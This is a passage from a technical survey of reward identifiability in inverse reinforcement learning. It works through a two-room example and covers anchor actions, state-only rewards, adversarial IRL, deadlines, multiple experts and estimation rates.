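Economists already knew most of this. Rawat and Rust trace the finding that choices alone don't determine rewards through several papers, from Hotz and Miller in 1993 to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. In what Kang calls the classical result, Magnac and Thesmar remove the ambiguity by assuming that the reward for one "anchor" action in each state is known.

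### Three rewards for the same stochastic expert

The stochastic expert stays in room 1 with probability 0.8 and in room 2 with probability 0.5. With $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, three choices of $v$ give the following rewards:

| v(1), v(2) | Stay in 1 | Leave 1 | Stay in 2 | Leave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 2, 0 | 0.777 | 0.391 | −0.693 | −1.693 |
| 4, 0 | 1.777 | 2.391 | −0.693 | −2.693 |

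When $v$ is zero everywhere, $Q$ equals the reward, and exponentiating the first row gives back 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. For the second row, we have to add the discounted value of the next room:

- $Q(1,\text{stay}) = 0.777 + 0.5\times2 = 1.777$
- $Q(1,\text{switch}) = 0.391 + 0.5\times0 = 0.391$
- $Q(2,\text{stay}) = -0.693 + 0.5\times0 = -0.693$
- $Q(2,\text{switch}) = -1.693 + 0.5\times2 = -0.693$.

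The gap between the two actions in room 1 is 1.386, or $\log 4$, so the expert stays four times as often as it leaves. In room 2 the gap is zero, so the expert chooses both actions equally often. The values are also correct, since $\log(e^{1.777}+e^{0.391})=2$ in room 1 and $\log(0.5+0.5)=0$ in room 2.

The reward in the first row is $\log\pi$. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator because it fits any behaviour perfectly without explaining it. An expert with this reward would get low reward for the actions it rarely takes and would have no reason to plan ahead.

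Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods make a similar assumption without stating it. Maximum-entropy methods often model a trajectory's probability as proportional to the exponential of its total reward times its transition probabilities, with the same constant of proportionality for every trajectory. This matches a soft-optimal expert only if the value function is constant, so the method treats the expert as if it cared only about immediate reward. The method can still reproduce the behaviour because the theorem allows any $v$, including a constant one.

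### What the odds reveal

Subtracting the identity for one action from the identity for another gives

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)} = Q(s,a)-Q(s,a').$$

The odds therefore measure differences in $Q$, which combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows. In the third row of the table, leaving room 1 gives a larger immediate reward than staying (2.391 against 1.777). The expert still stays 80% of the time, because staying keeps it in a room worth 4 and leaving takes it to one worth 0. We can't tell from its choices which action gives the larger immediate reward.

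Some combinations of rewards are identifiable. In each row, the immediate advantages of staying over switching in rooms 1 and 2 add up to the same total: 1.386 + 0, 0.386 + 1 and −0.614 + 2 all equal 1.386. So the learner can infer the expert's total preference for staying, but not how much of it belongs to each room.

The odds only compare actions available in the same state, so they don't show whether the expert would rather be in room 1 or room 2. But they are enough to compare two plans that start from the same state in the same environment. Starting from room 1, always staying is worth −0.45 under the first reward and always switching is worth −2.61. Under the second reward, the plans are worth 1.55 and −0.61. The difference is 2.16 under all three rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves this in general. If the dynamics and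 discount factor stay the same and we fix the unit $\lambda$, using $\log\pi$ as the reward ranks any two policies as the true reward would.

### The scale of the noise

If $\lambda$ is unknown, so is the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward and $\lambda$ by 10 also multiplies every $Q$ by 10, so $Q/\lambda$ and the policy don't change. The demonstrations therefore constrain only the ratio of the rewards to $\lambda$, and an unknown $\lambda$ adds one free parameter to the $n$ that were already free.

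In the shock model, $\lambda$ sets the size of the shocks, which are the expert's passing preferences and have a standard deviation of about $1.28\lambda$. An expert that leaves room 1 on 20% of its visits might have a weak preference for staying and small shocks, or a strong preference and large shocks. If a second expert leaves on 5% of its visits, we can't tell whether it has a stronger preference for staying or smaller shocks.

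Rescaling the reward preserves the sign of every difference in value, so it also preserves the ranking of policies. A statement such as "leaving costs this person 20 dollars" requires a scale from another source, such as a reward already known in dollars.

### Noise that has nothing to do with value

The odds measure value only if the expert makes worse mistakes less often. Suppose instead that an expert takes its best action on 98% of steps and chooses between the two actions with equal probability on the other 2%. The worse action then has probability 0.01 in every state, whether it lowers the expert's return by 0.1 or 100.

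This noise helps the learner identify the dynamics, but it adds no information about the reward. As with a deterministic expert, the learner can tell which action is best in each state but not how much better it is than the others.

A learner that wrongly assumed soft-optimality would infer that every mistake lowers value by $\lambda\log 99$, or about $4.6\lambda$. It could not detect its error from the data, because by the theorem, any policy that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the expert chooses actions as the model assumes.

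### Why near-deterministic experts are hard to read

In practice the learner has to estimate $\pi$ and take its logarithm, which magnifies errors in small probabilities. Estimating a probability of 0.5 as 0.499 changes its logarithm by 0.002, but estimating 0.002 as 0.001 changes it by 0.69. If the learner estimates a true probability $p$ from counts over $m$ visits, the standard error of the estimated logarithm is roughly $\sqrt{(1-p)/(pm)}$.

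| Probability of the action | Standard error of its log after 10,000 visits | Chance of no examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | negligible |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | negligible |
| 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | about 1 | 37% |

If the action never appears, counting gives it an estimated probability of zero and a reward of minus infinity, but the data justify only a bound. After 10,000 visits without the action, its probability is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence, so $-\lambda\log\pi$ is at least $8.1\lambda$. This is a little more than a deterministic expert reveals in theory, but it still puts no upper limit on $-\lambda\log\pi$.

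Less noise (a smaller $\lambda$) improves the reward estimates for actions the expert takes often, because the error in the reward is $\lambda$ times the error in $\log\pi$. But it also makes the worse actions exponentially rarer, so the estimates for them get worse.

Error bounds can hide this problem because they usually average the squared error, weighting each action by how often the expert takes it. A rare action has a squared error of about $(1-p)/(pm)$ but a weight of only $p$, so it contributes about $(1-p)/m$, hardly more than a common one. The average can therefore be small even if the reward for a rare action is badly wrong.

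### How fast the estimates improve

An estimator needs a single target, so most recent work picks one reward from the set before studying how quickly the estimate approaches it. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the $v$ that minimises the average squared reward along the expert's path. In the two-room house, this gives $v\approx(1.18, 0.94)$, with rewards of 0.37 for staying in room 1, −0.90 for leaving it, −0.22 for staying in room 2 and −0.34 for leaving it. The demonstrations give no reason to prefer this reward to the three in the table. Belomestny and colleagues present it as a canonical representative and say clearly that the choice doesn't remove the ambiguity.

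Their data come from one long run of $N$ steps in which successive states are correlated. These $N$ steps carry about as much information as $N/\tau$ independent ones, where the mixing time $\tau$ is roughly the number of steps until the state hardly depends on where the run started. If a model with $D$ parameters can represent the policy, the squared error of the reward is of order $\lambda^2D\tau/N$, up to logarithmic factors.

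When the learner knows only that $Q$ is a smooth function of a $d$-dimensional state, the squared error falls more slowly, as

$$\left(\frac{\lambda^2k\tau}{N}\right)^{2b/(2b+d)},$$

where $b$ measures the smoothness. With $b=2$ and $d=4$ the exponent is one half, so halving the typical error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for the parametric model. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same dependence on $N$, $k$ and $\lambda$, which means that better algorithms can't improve much on this. The lower bound holds even for a learner that is told $v$, so the difficulty lies in estimating $\log\pi$.

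These results assume that $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are known, that the run mixes quickly, and that every action probability stays above some floor $\alpha$. The upper bounds are for an idealised calculation that uses the exact dynamics. Approximating the dynamics from the recorded run adds further error.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* uses standard tools instead. A classifier predicts the expert's action from the state, which gives an estimate of $\log\pi$. A series of regressions then solves a linear Bellman equation for the $v$ that satisfies a chosen normalisation, such as a known average reward in each state. If the models are simple enough and can represent the right functions, the unsquared error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded transitions.

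The error bound also contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and a coverage factor, which is large if the normalisation depends on actions or states that are rare in the data. The policy-estimation part of the bound has a further factor of $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the smallest action probability. For a near-deterministic expert with $p=0.0001$, this factor is 100. Belomestny and colleagues use the same frequency-weighted average, but their corresponding step adds only a factor that grows with $\log(1/\alpha)$, so the $1/\sqrt{p}$ factor probably comes partly from the method of proof. The 2025 paper suggests setting a minimum for estimated probabilities, which keeps the logarithm stable but makes rare actions look better than they are.

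The same paper tested the method in simulations with 2,500 trajectories, increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40. With 40 actions, an older method, which has to learn a key quantity from the steps where the expert took one particular action, had a mean squared error above 4. The new method's error stayed below 0.5 because its regressions use all the transitions.

If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the learner only has to find the weights. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study tasks of fixed length and choose the weights that minimize the expert's shortfall relative to the soft-optimal policy. This calculation depends on the demonstrations only through the average features along the expert's trajectories. With $n$ trajectories, the error in that average is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The error in the weights is of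 the same order if the shortfall, as a function of the weights, curves upwards in every direction, so their squared error then falls as $1/n$.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over trajectories shrinks at the same rate towards the lowest value the features allow. Earlier guarantees for the corresponding loss had a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so reducing the bound tenfold took 100 times as many demonstrations. It now takes about ten times as many.

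Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no estimator of the weights can do better, up to logarithmic factors, when the dynamics are deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal for some combination of the features. With random transitions, their upper bound can be larger. Maximum likelihood might then be more accurate, but it can have several local optima, and nobody knows whether an algorithm can be both statistically optimal and practical to run.

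Potential shaping doesn't change the loss, so the weights achieve the fast rate only if no combination of features amounts to potential shaping. The demonstrations don't have to cover every state evenly, but they identify rewards only up to shaping and changes in situations that have probability zero. For example, if the house had a sealed third room, the rewards there could be anything. A soft-optimal expert never rules out an action completely, so although it might reach some situations very rarely, its reward doesn't affect which ones have probability zero.

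Often we want to estimate a specific quantity, such as how much better one policy is than another, with a confidence interval. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) develops a method that estimates the policy and dynamics with flexible machine learning, computes the quantity from them, and corrects for the effect of small errors in those estimates. The resulting estimate's error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and is approximately normal, with the lowest variance achievable in large samples. The method can also estimate how well the expert would do if some actions became unavailable and it adjusted its behaviour.

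This requires independent runs of fixed length, a known discount factor, initial estimates accurate enough for the correction to work, and action probabilities that stay above a fixed positive level. In the house, we could use the method to put an interval around the 2.16 advantage of always staying over always switching. Part of that number is $\log 0.2$, which the learner estimates from the fifth of visits to room 1 on which the expert leaves. If the expert left only once in 10,000 visits, the interval would depend on a handful of examples, and we could not rely much on a guarantee for large samples.

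## Which assumptions single out one reward?

A soft-optimal expert's demonstrations determine the reward except for one free number per state, the value $v(s)$. An assumption that singles out one reward must therefore fix $v$, at least up to a constant. Researchers have done this by supplying the reward of one action in each state, by ruling out rewards that depend on the action, and by studying experts who face a deadline. In all three approaches, the learner already knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the noise level. The examples below set $\lambda=1$.

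### Anchor actions

An anchor is an action whose reward the learner knows in advance in every state. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that preferences for one reference action, together with the discount factor and the distribution of the private shocks, determine the rewards of all other actions. Kang gives the proof in three steps. Let $a_s$ be the anchor in state $s$ and $r_0(s)$ its known reward.

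First, the odds give the difference in $Q$ between each action and the anchor. The learner then needs only the anchor's own $Q$, for which it has two expressions. The soft-optimal identity gives $Q(s,a_s)=V(s)+\log\pi(a_s|s)$, and the definition of $Q$ gives $r_0(s)$ plus the discounted value of the next state. Setting them equal gives

$$V(s) = r_0(s)-\log\pi(a_s|s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a_s)V(s').$$

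This is a linear system with one equation and one unknown for each state. It has the same form as the value equation of an agent that always takes the anchor action and collects $r_0(s)-\log\pi(a_s|s)$ at each step, so it has exactly one solution. Substituting this solution $V$ into $r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)V(s')$ gives the reward.

In the two-room house, suppose we know that switching has a reward of 0 in both rooms. For the expert that stays with probability 0.8 in room 1 and 0.5 in room 2, the equations are $V(1)=1.609+0.5V(2)$ and $V(2)=0.693+0.5V(1)$. The solution is $V(1)\approx2.61$ and $V(2)\approx2.00$, so staying has a reward of 1.08 in room 1 and 0.31 in room 2.

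Kang's example of an anchor is replacing the engine in Rust's bus model, where the modeller specifies the cost of a new engine in advance. A replacement always leads to a new engine, so the last term of the linear equation is the same at every mileage. If the replacement cost is also the same, the values at two mileages differ only in $-\log\pi(\text{replace}|s)$. Suppose the manager replaces 1% of engines per month at one mileage and 10% at a higher one. The value at the higher mileage is $\log 10\approx2.3$ lower, and the third step gives the running costs. If the anchor is rarely chosen, all the estimates are unreliable, because each value depends on the anchor's log-probability.

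### Is the anchor a harmless convention?

Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation and not a restriction, because it sets the location of the reward without limiting which preferences the model can represent. It's true that any policy with positive probabilities fits some reward, whatever payoff we give the anchor. But this also means that the expert's behaviour can never show that we chose the wrong payoff. These three assumptions all reproduce the same expert exactly:

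| Assumption | Stay in 1 | Leave 1 | Stay in 2 | Leave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching has reward 0 | 1.08 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Staying has reward 0 | 0 | −1.86 | 0 | 0.47 |
| The two actions average 0 in each room | 0.64 | −0.64 | 0.06 | −0.06 |

The three rewards differ on whether the expert gets more immediate reward from staying in room 2 or from leaving it. At most one of them is correct.

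The harm from a wrong anchor depends on whether the error varies between states. If the assumed payoff is too high by $c$ everywhere, every inferred reward is too high by $c$, which changes no decision in an endless task. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) compares such shifts to the choice between Celsius and Kelvin, but warns against comparing values by percentage even then. With a reward of 0 for switching, room 1 is worth 31% more than room 2. With a reward of 1 for switching, both values rise by 2 and the percentage falls to 15%.

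Now suppose the error is $e(s)$ and differs between states. Let $w(s)$ be the expected discounted sum of these errors for an agent that always takes the anchor action. The inferred reward for action $a$ is then wrong by

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,w(s').$$

This is potential shaping with $-w$ as the potential, which is why the fit to the behaviour stays perfect.

*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) works out such an error for farmers who choose between corn and soybeans each year. Setting the soybean payoff to zero ignores that soybeans may do better in a field that grew corn the year before. The inferred payoff of corn then equals its true margin over soybeans plus the discounted benefit to next year's soybeans. With a benefit of $50 an acre and a discount factor of 0.95, corn would look $47.50 an acre more profitable than it is.

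*Identification and Anchors*, the documentation for econirl, a software package for these models, treats the anchor as an identifying assumption that choices cannot prove, and warns that a wrong anchor can distort predictions. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports a 2014 result by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki that, in models of firms, the usual zero payoffs do no harm when predicting the effect of a known change in profits, but for other questions the bias can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Calling the anchor a "normalisation" is therefore fair only when its error is constant or does not affect the answer.

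An anchor measured from data is safer than one chosen by convention. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the learner needs only a known average of the reward over actions in each state, not the reward of any single action. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a second dataset can supply this average if it records the outcomes that people with the same reward and policy obtained in each state. The mean outcome in each state can then serve as the anchor. For the house, this would mean measuring the expert's average reward per step in each room.

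The discount factor is an assumption too, and behaviour alone doesn't reveal it. Magnac and Thesmar show that an extra restriction can identify it. The restriction concerns the difference in value between taking an action now and the reference action next, and taking the reference action both times, with the best behaviour afterwards in both cases. If we know that this difference is the same in two states, we usually get an equation with $\gamma$ as its only unknown. In the house, if the action is staying and the reference action is switching, the difference is $1.386-0.916\gamma$ in room 1 and $0.916\gamma$ in room 2. If we knew these were equal, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.76.

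### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose the expert cares about where it is and not about what it does there. The reward formula must then give the same answer for every action in a state. For any action $a$ and a reference action $a_0$, this requires

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a_0|s)} = \gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T(s'|s,a_0)-T(s'|s,a)\big]\big(-v(s')\big).$$

The left side is known, so these are linear equations in $v$. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward exists exactly when the equations have a solution.

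In the house, the log-odds of staying must be $0.5(v(1)-v(2))$ in room 1 and $0.5(v(2)-v(1))$ in room 2. These are negatives of each other, so the two probabilities of staying must add up to 1. An expert that stays with probability 0.8 in room 1 and 0.2 in room 2 satisfies this condition. Its log-odds in room 1 are $\ln 4$, so $v(1)-v(2)=2\ln 4\approx2.77$. The reward difference between the rooms is also 2.77, because both rooms offer the same destinations and therefore have the same future value.

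No state-only reward fits the expert with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, because its behaviour in room 1 requires $v(1)-v(2)=2.77$ and its behaviour in room 2 requires $v(1)-v(2)=0$. Unlike an anchor, the state-only assumption can therefore conflict with the data. Cao and colleagues suggest that the learner could then use the least-squares solution for $v$. For this expert, that gives a reward 1.16 higher in room 1 than in room 2, plus 0.69 for staying instead of switching in either room. This suggests the simple hypothesis that the expert prefers room 1 and dislikes moving.

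Passing the test doesn't prove the assumption. An expert that didn't care about the rooms, but got a reward of 1.39 for choosing "stay" in room 1 and "switch" in room 2, would also choose those actions with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.2.

Even if the reward depends only on the state, the equations may have many solutions. Cao and colleagues show that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when only constant functions $v$ have, in each state, the same expected next value under every action. With deterministic transitions, this condition holds exactly when all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state has one action leading to the first and another leading to the second, or if a chain of such links connects them.

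The two rooms are linked, because the expert can reach either of them from room 1. Suppose there is now a hallway between them, and the agent can enter either room from the hallway but must return to the hallway on the next step. The rooms are still linked, but no state leads to both a room and the hallway. With a discount factor of one half, adding 1 to the hallway's reward and subtracting 2 from each room's doesn't change behaviour, because the 2 lost in the next room is discounted to 1 and cancels the 1 gained in the hallway. The learner can therefore compare the rooms' rewards with each other but not with the hallway's.

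With random transitions, links between states are not enough to single out one reward. The actions must also have sufficiently different effects. In an environment with a single action that can lead anywhere, all states are linked, but the expert never makes a choice. Cao and colleagues prove that the linking condition is sufficient again if each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition rows as it has possible next states.

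### Adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the state-only assumption into a method for large problems with unknown dynamics. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) trains a policy to imitate the expert and a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the policy's transitions from the expert's. The discriminator gives each transition a score

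$$f(s,a,s') = g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),$$

where $g$ is meant to become the reward and $h$ the shaping potential. It then estimates the probability that the transition came from the expert as

$$D = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a|s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy. The policy receives $\log D-\log(1-D)$ as its reward. This simplifies to $f-\log\pi$, so the policy maximises the score plus its own entropy. The two models take turns improving.

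If the policy ends up matching the expert, the optimal discriminator outputs $D=1/2$ everywhere. That happens exactly when $e^f=\pi(a|s)$, so $f=\log\pi$. Kang stresses that a learner gets the same information by estimating how often the expert takes each action. Whether AIRL has found the reward depends entirely on whether $\log\pi$ splits into $g$ and $h$ in only one way. If $g$ may depend on the action, the split isn't unique, because under deterministic dynamics any $h$ works with $g(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)-\gamma h(s')+h(s)$.

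Kang proves that the split is unique, up to a constant, under four restrictions, and shows what goes wrong without each:

- The true reward and $g$ both depend only on the state. For the expert with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, no $g(s)$ and $h(s)$ make the score equal $\log\pi$ for all four moves.
- The dynamics are deterministic. If leaving room 1 worked only half the time, the same choice would lead to different next states and so to different scores, unless $h(1)=h(2)$. But $\log\pi(\text{switch}|1)$ is a single number.
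- All states are linked, and every state can follow some other state or itself. Otherwise $h$ can shift separately in different parts of the environment.
- Training reaches the exact optimum, and the discriminator is flexible enough to represent it. Before that point, the score partly reflects the current policy instead of the expert.

Under these conditions, $h(s)=V(s)+c$ and $g(s)=r(s)+(1-\gamma)c$. For the expert with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the two moves out of room 1 give $h(1)-h(2)=2.77$. Comparing the moves that end in room 1 then gives $g(1)-g(2)=2.77$, the same answer as before.

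Kang notes that a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues replaces $h(s')$ with its expected value, so the score no longer depends on which next state occurs. This removes the mismatch under random dynamics, but the split is unique only if the actions' effects vary enough, as in Cao and colleagues' condition. Fu and colleagues introduced the linking condition, which they called decomposability. Cao and colleagues found its treatment of actions imprecise, and *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes cases where AIRL fails even though the condition holds.

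In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the state-only restriction made a large difference. They drew random transition matrices for environments with 16 states and four actions, where only one state gave a reward. AIRL recovered that reward when $g$ depended only on the state. When $g$ could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped reward, and a policy trained on it under new dynamics did hardly better than random behaviour. In another test, AIRL learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards. A new policy trained on this reward with two of the robot's legs disabled scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for a copied policy.

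Restricting the reward to depend only on the state could also lower performance. When Fu and colleagues tested plain imitation on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 with an action-dependent reward and 892 with a state-only one.

### Experts who face a deadline

A deadline helps single out the reward because the future matters less as the deadline approaches, while the immediate reward stays the same. Suppose one expert gets a reward of 1 for each step in room 1, and another gets 0.5 for choosing "stay" in room 1 or "switch" in room 2. In an endless task, both head for room 1 on 62% of steps. If the task ends after a known number of decisions and nothing has value afterwards, the first expert chooses each action half the time on the last decision, because it no longer matters where it ends up, while the second still heads for room 1 62% of the time.

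The learner can work backwards from the last decision, where the first expert's even odds show that both actions give it the same immediate reward. One step earlier, its log-odds of heading for room 1 are 0.5. This preference must come entirely from the discounted future value, so room 1 is worth 1 more than room 2 at the last decision. Since only one decision is left at that point, the reward is also 1 higher in room 1.

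Cao and colleagues turn this into a general theorem for runs of $T$ decisions from a starting state $s_0$. Let $v(s)$ be the value of state $s$ at the last decision. The soft-optimal identity holds for every action, including bad ones, so for any fixed sequence of actions we can apply it at each step and get

$$V_0(s_0) = \sum_s d(s)\,v(s) + G.$$

Here $V_0(s_0)$ is the value at the start, $d(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$ under that sequence, and $G$ is a number the learner can compute from the policy, the dynamics and the reward for the final state. Each sequence gives another equation for the same unknowns. Two conditions make them sufficient:

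- Full access: every state has a positive probability of being the state at the last decision.
- Full action-rank: the visit vectors $d$ from different action sequences include $n$ linearly independent ones, where $n$ is the number of states.

The reward is identifiable up to a constant when both conditions hold, but not when there is full access without full action-rank. In the house, two decisions starting in room 1 are enough, because staying first gives the visit vector (1.5, 0) and switching first gives (1, 0.5), which are linearly independent.

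Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) proved a related result for deterministic environments in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In these environments, their model makes the probability of a run proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the learner can directly compare the total rewards of runs from the same start. They call this weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means recovering the reward of each state-action pair up to a constant, which requires runs that combine the pairs in enough different ways.

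Their condition uses a graph whose nodes are the state-action pairs, with an arrow from each pair to every pair that can follow it. If some starting pair can reach every pair in exactly $T_0$ steps, a horizon of at least $2T_0$ gives strong identifiability. When every pair can eventually reach every other, such a $T_0$ exists exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. A single action that leaves the agent where it is, such as "stay" in the house, makes the graph aperiodic. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend letting a mouse stay still in a maze if researchers want to infer what it values from its path.

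Neither theorem applies to the house with a hallway, because the environment is periodic. An agent that starts in the hallway is there on every even-numbered step and in one of the rooms on every odd-numbered step. No horizon gives full access, because the agent's possible locations at any given step never include both the hallway and a room. Adding 1 to the hallway's reward and subtracting 2 from the rooms' changes the total of every run by the same amount, so the agent's choices don't reveal the difference. If the agent could also wait in the hallway, two decisions would be enough. Waiting isn't essential, since Cao and colleagues give an example with cycles of lengths 2 and 3 where a horizon of 7 steps is enough.

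Random transitions can make the reward impossible to identify even when every state is accessible. Kim and colleagues point out that if every action leads to a uniformly random state, an expert that gets 10 more reward in one state acts just like an expert that gets the same reward everywhere. For state-only rewards, Cao and colleagues extend the guarantees to random transitions if the actions' effects vary enough.

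Magnac and Thesmar found that a known end date adds no identifying power, which seems to contradict the results above. Their finding differs because they treat time as part of the state, so the reward may change from one date to the next, and each date brings new unknowns. Cao and colleagues' theorem requires the reward to be the same at every step, and identification comes mostly from this requirement.

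The expert must also know about the deadline and take it into account. If the expert with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 ignored it, its policy would stay the same to the end. A learner that assumed the expert was planning for the deadline would conclude that the future never affected its choices, and would infer $\log\pi$ as the reward, up to a constant, with a perfect fit. Checking for a change in behaviour near the end also takes more data, because the learner has to estimate a separate policy for each time step from many complete runs.

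## How much does it help to watch experts in several environments?

Watching two soft-optimal experts with the same reward is often enough to determine that reward up to a constant, if the experts face different dynamics or discount the future at different rates. With one expert, the learner can't tell how much of a preference comes from the immediate reward and how much from the value of what follows. A second expert weighs these differently, which lets the learner separate them.

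Suppose the stochastic expert in the two-room house gets 0.777 for staying in room 1, 0.391 for leaving it, −0.693 for staying in room 2 and −1.693 for leaving it. A second expert has the same reward but a discount factor of 0, so it cares only about the immediate reward. It stays with probability 0.595 in room 1 and 0.731 in room 2. With $\lambda=1$, the two experts' log-odds of staying in room 1 are

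$$1.386 = r(1,\text{stay})-r(1,\text{switch})+0.5\,[V(1)-V(2)], \qquad 0.386 = r(1,\text{stay})-r(1,\text{switch}),$$

where $V$ is the first expert's value function. Subtracting gives $1 = 0.5\,[V(1)-V(2)]$, so room 1 is worth 2 more than room 2. The reward formula then gives all four rewards, up to a constant added to each. Neither expert's odds could have revealed this alone.

Room 2 provides a check. The two experts' log-odds of staying there are 0 and 1, so $-1 = 0.5\,[V(2)-V(1)]$, which gives the same gap of 2. If the second expert had stayed in room 2 half the time, this equation would have given a gap of 0, and no single reward could have explained both experts. Unlike an anchor, the assumption of a shared reward can therefore be tested against the data.

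### The general condition

Write $\gamma$, $T$, $\pi$ and $v$ for the first expert's discount factor, dynamics, policy and value function, and put a tilde on the second expert's. Each policy gives an expression for the same reward, so for every state and action

$$\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)v(s') = \lambda\log\tilde\pi(a|s)+\tilde v(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'|s,a)\tilde v(s').$$

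The learner knows everything here except $v$ and $\tilde v$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this is a linear system of $nk$ equations in $2n$ unknowns. Any two solutions differ by a pair of functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ that satisfy

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)w(s') = \tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'|s,a)\tilde w(s') \quad\text{for all } s,a.$$

Constant functions always satisfy this equation, with $w=c$ and $\tilde w=c(1-\gamma)/(1-\tilde\gamma)$. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant in every solution. In that case the system determines $v$ up to a constant, and $v$ determines the reward. They therefore prove that, for a value-distinguishing pair, at most one reward fits both experts, up to a constant.

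They tested this on a random environment with 10 states and five actions, giving the learner the exact policies so there was no sampling error. From one policy with a discount factor of 0.95, the learner found rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added a second policy with a discount factor of 0.25, the learner recovered the true reward up to a constant, and the remaining numerical errors were about ten times smaller than before.

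The definition is awkward to check directly, but *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent test that a computer can run. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the linear system's coefficient matrix, which has $2n$ columns, has rank $2n-1$. The difference of 1 corresponds to the constant functions. For the two experts in the house, the rank is 3, as required.

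In 100 random environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. On a grid of 100 squares, it was enough to lower the chance that a move went to a random neighbouring square from 40% to 20%, with the same discount factor. Changing only the discount factor also worked. Rolland and colleagues point out that if a single expert adapts to an environment that changes over time, while the expert's reward stays the same, the learner can treat each period as a separate expert.

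### What more experts cannot reveal

If the environments differ only in their discount factors, the rank test reduces to the condition under which one expert identifies a state-only reward, if one exists. That condition requires the actions to have sufficiently different effects. Cao and colleagues show that two discount factors are enough in one-dimensional problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, which makes sense as long as the action shifts the state.

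The house with a hallway between the rooms fails the condition because every agent there spends every other step in the hallway. A second discount factor therefore can't reveal what the hallway is worth, unless the agent can also wait there.

Rolland and colleagues prove more broadly that no number of experts can identify the full reward when the environment has exogenous variables, which evolve without any influence from the agent or the rest of the state. Suppose it sometimes rains on the house, and an expert gets an extra reward of 5 on every rainy step. It gets this bonus whatever it does, so it behaves like an expert that doesn't care about rain. Watching more experts in wetter or drier climates doesn't help, because none of them can influence the weather either. Their behavior can still reveal whether they prefer room 1 more strongly when it rains.

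Such variables are common in economics, where firms respond to demand and markets they don't control. Rolland and colleagues tested a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity changes on its own. The model had 400 states, from 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, so passing the test required a rank of 799. Two environments that differed in how much productivity fluctuated gave a rank of 552, leaving 247 free numbers besides the constant. Arbitrary bonuses for the 20 productivity levels account for 19 of these, so the two environments must also have been too similar in other ways.

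Restricting the form of the reward solved the problem. In this model, the reward is a weighted sum of the firm's output, its capital after depreciation and its investment. When the learner was given these features, the rank rose to 803, the highest possible value for 400 states and three features. The learner could then recover the weights exactly, and there was no free constant because no combination of the three features is constant. This depends on having the right features, because the inferred weights would be wrong if one were missing.

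In a grid world with wind as an exogenous variable, each new expert up to the fourth narrowed the set of possible rewards, but further experts did not narrow it any more. Rolland and colleagues suspect that the number of useful experts depends on how many directions the wind can blow in. The remaining rewards were still good enough to predict behaviour under other wind patterns.

### How different the experts need to be

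Two nearly identical environments can pass the rank test, which gives only a yes-or-no answer, and still be almost useless for recovering the reward. Cao and colleagues note that the reliability of the recovered reward depends mainly on the ratio of the linear system's largest singular value to its second-smallest. (The smallest is always zero because of the constant functions.) When this ratio is large, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

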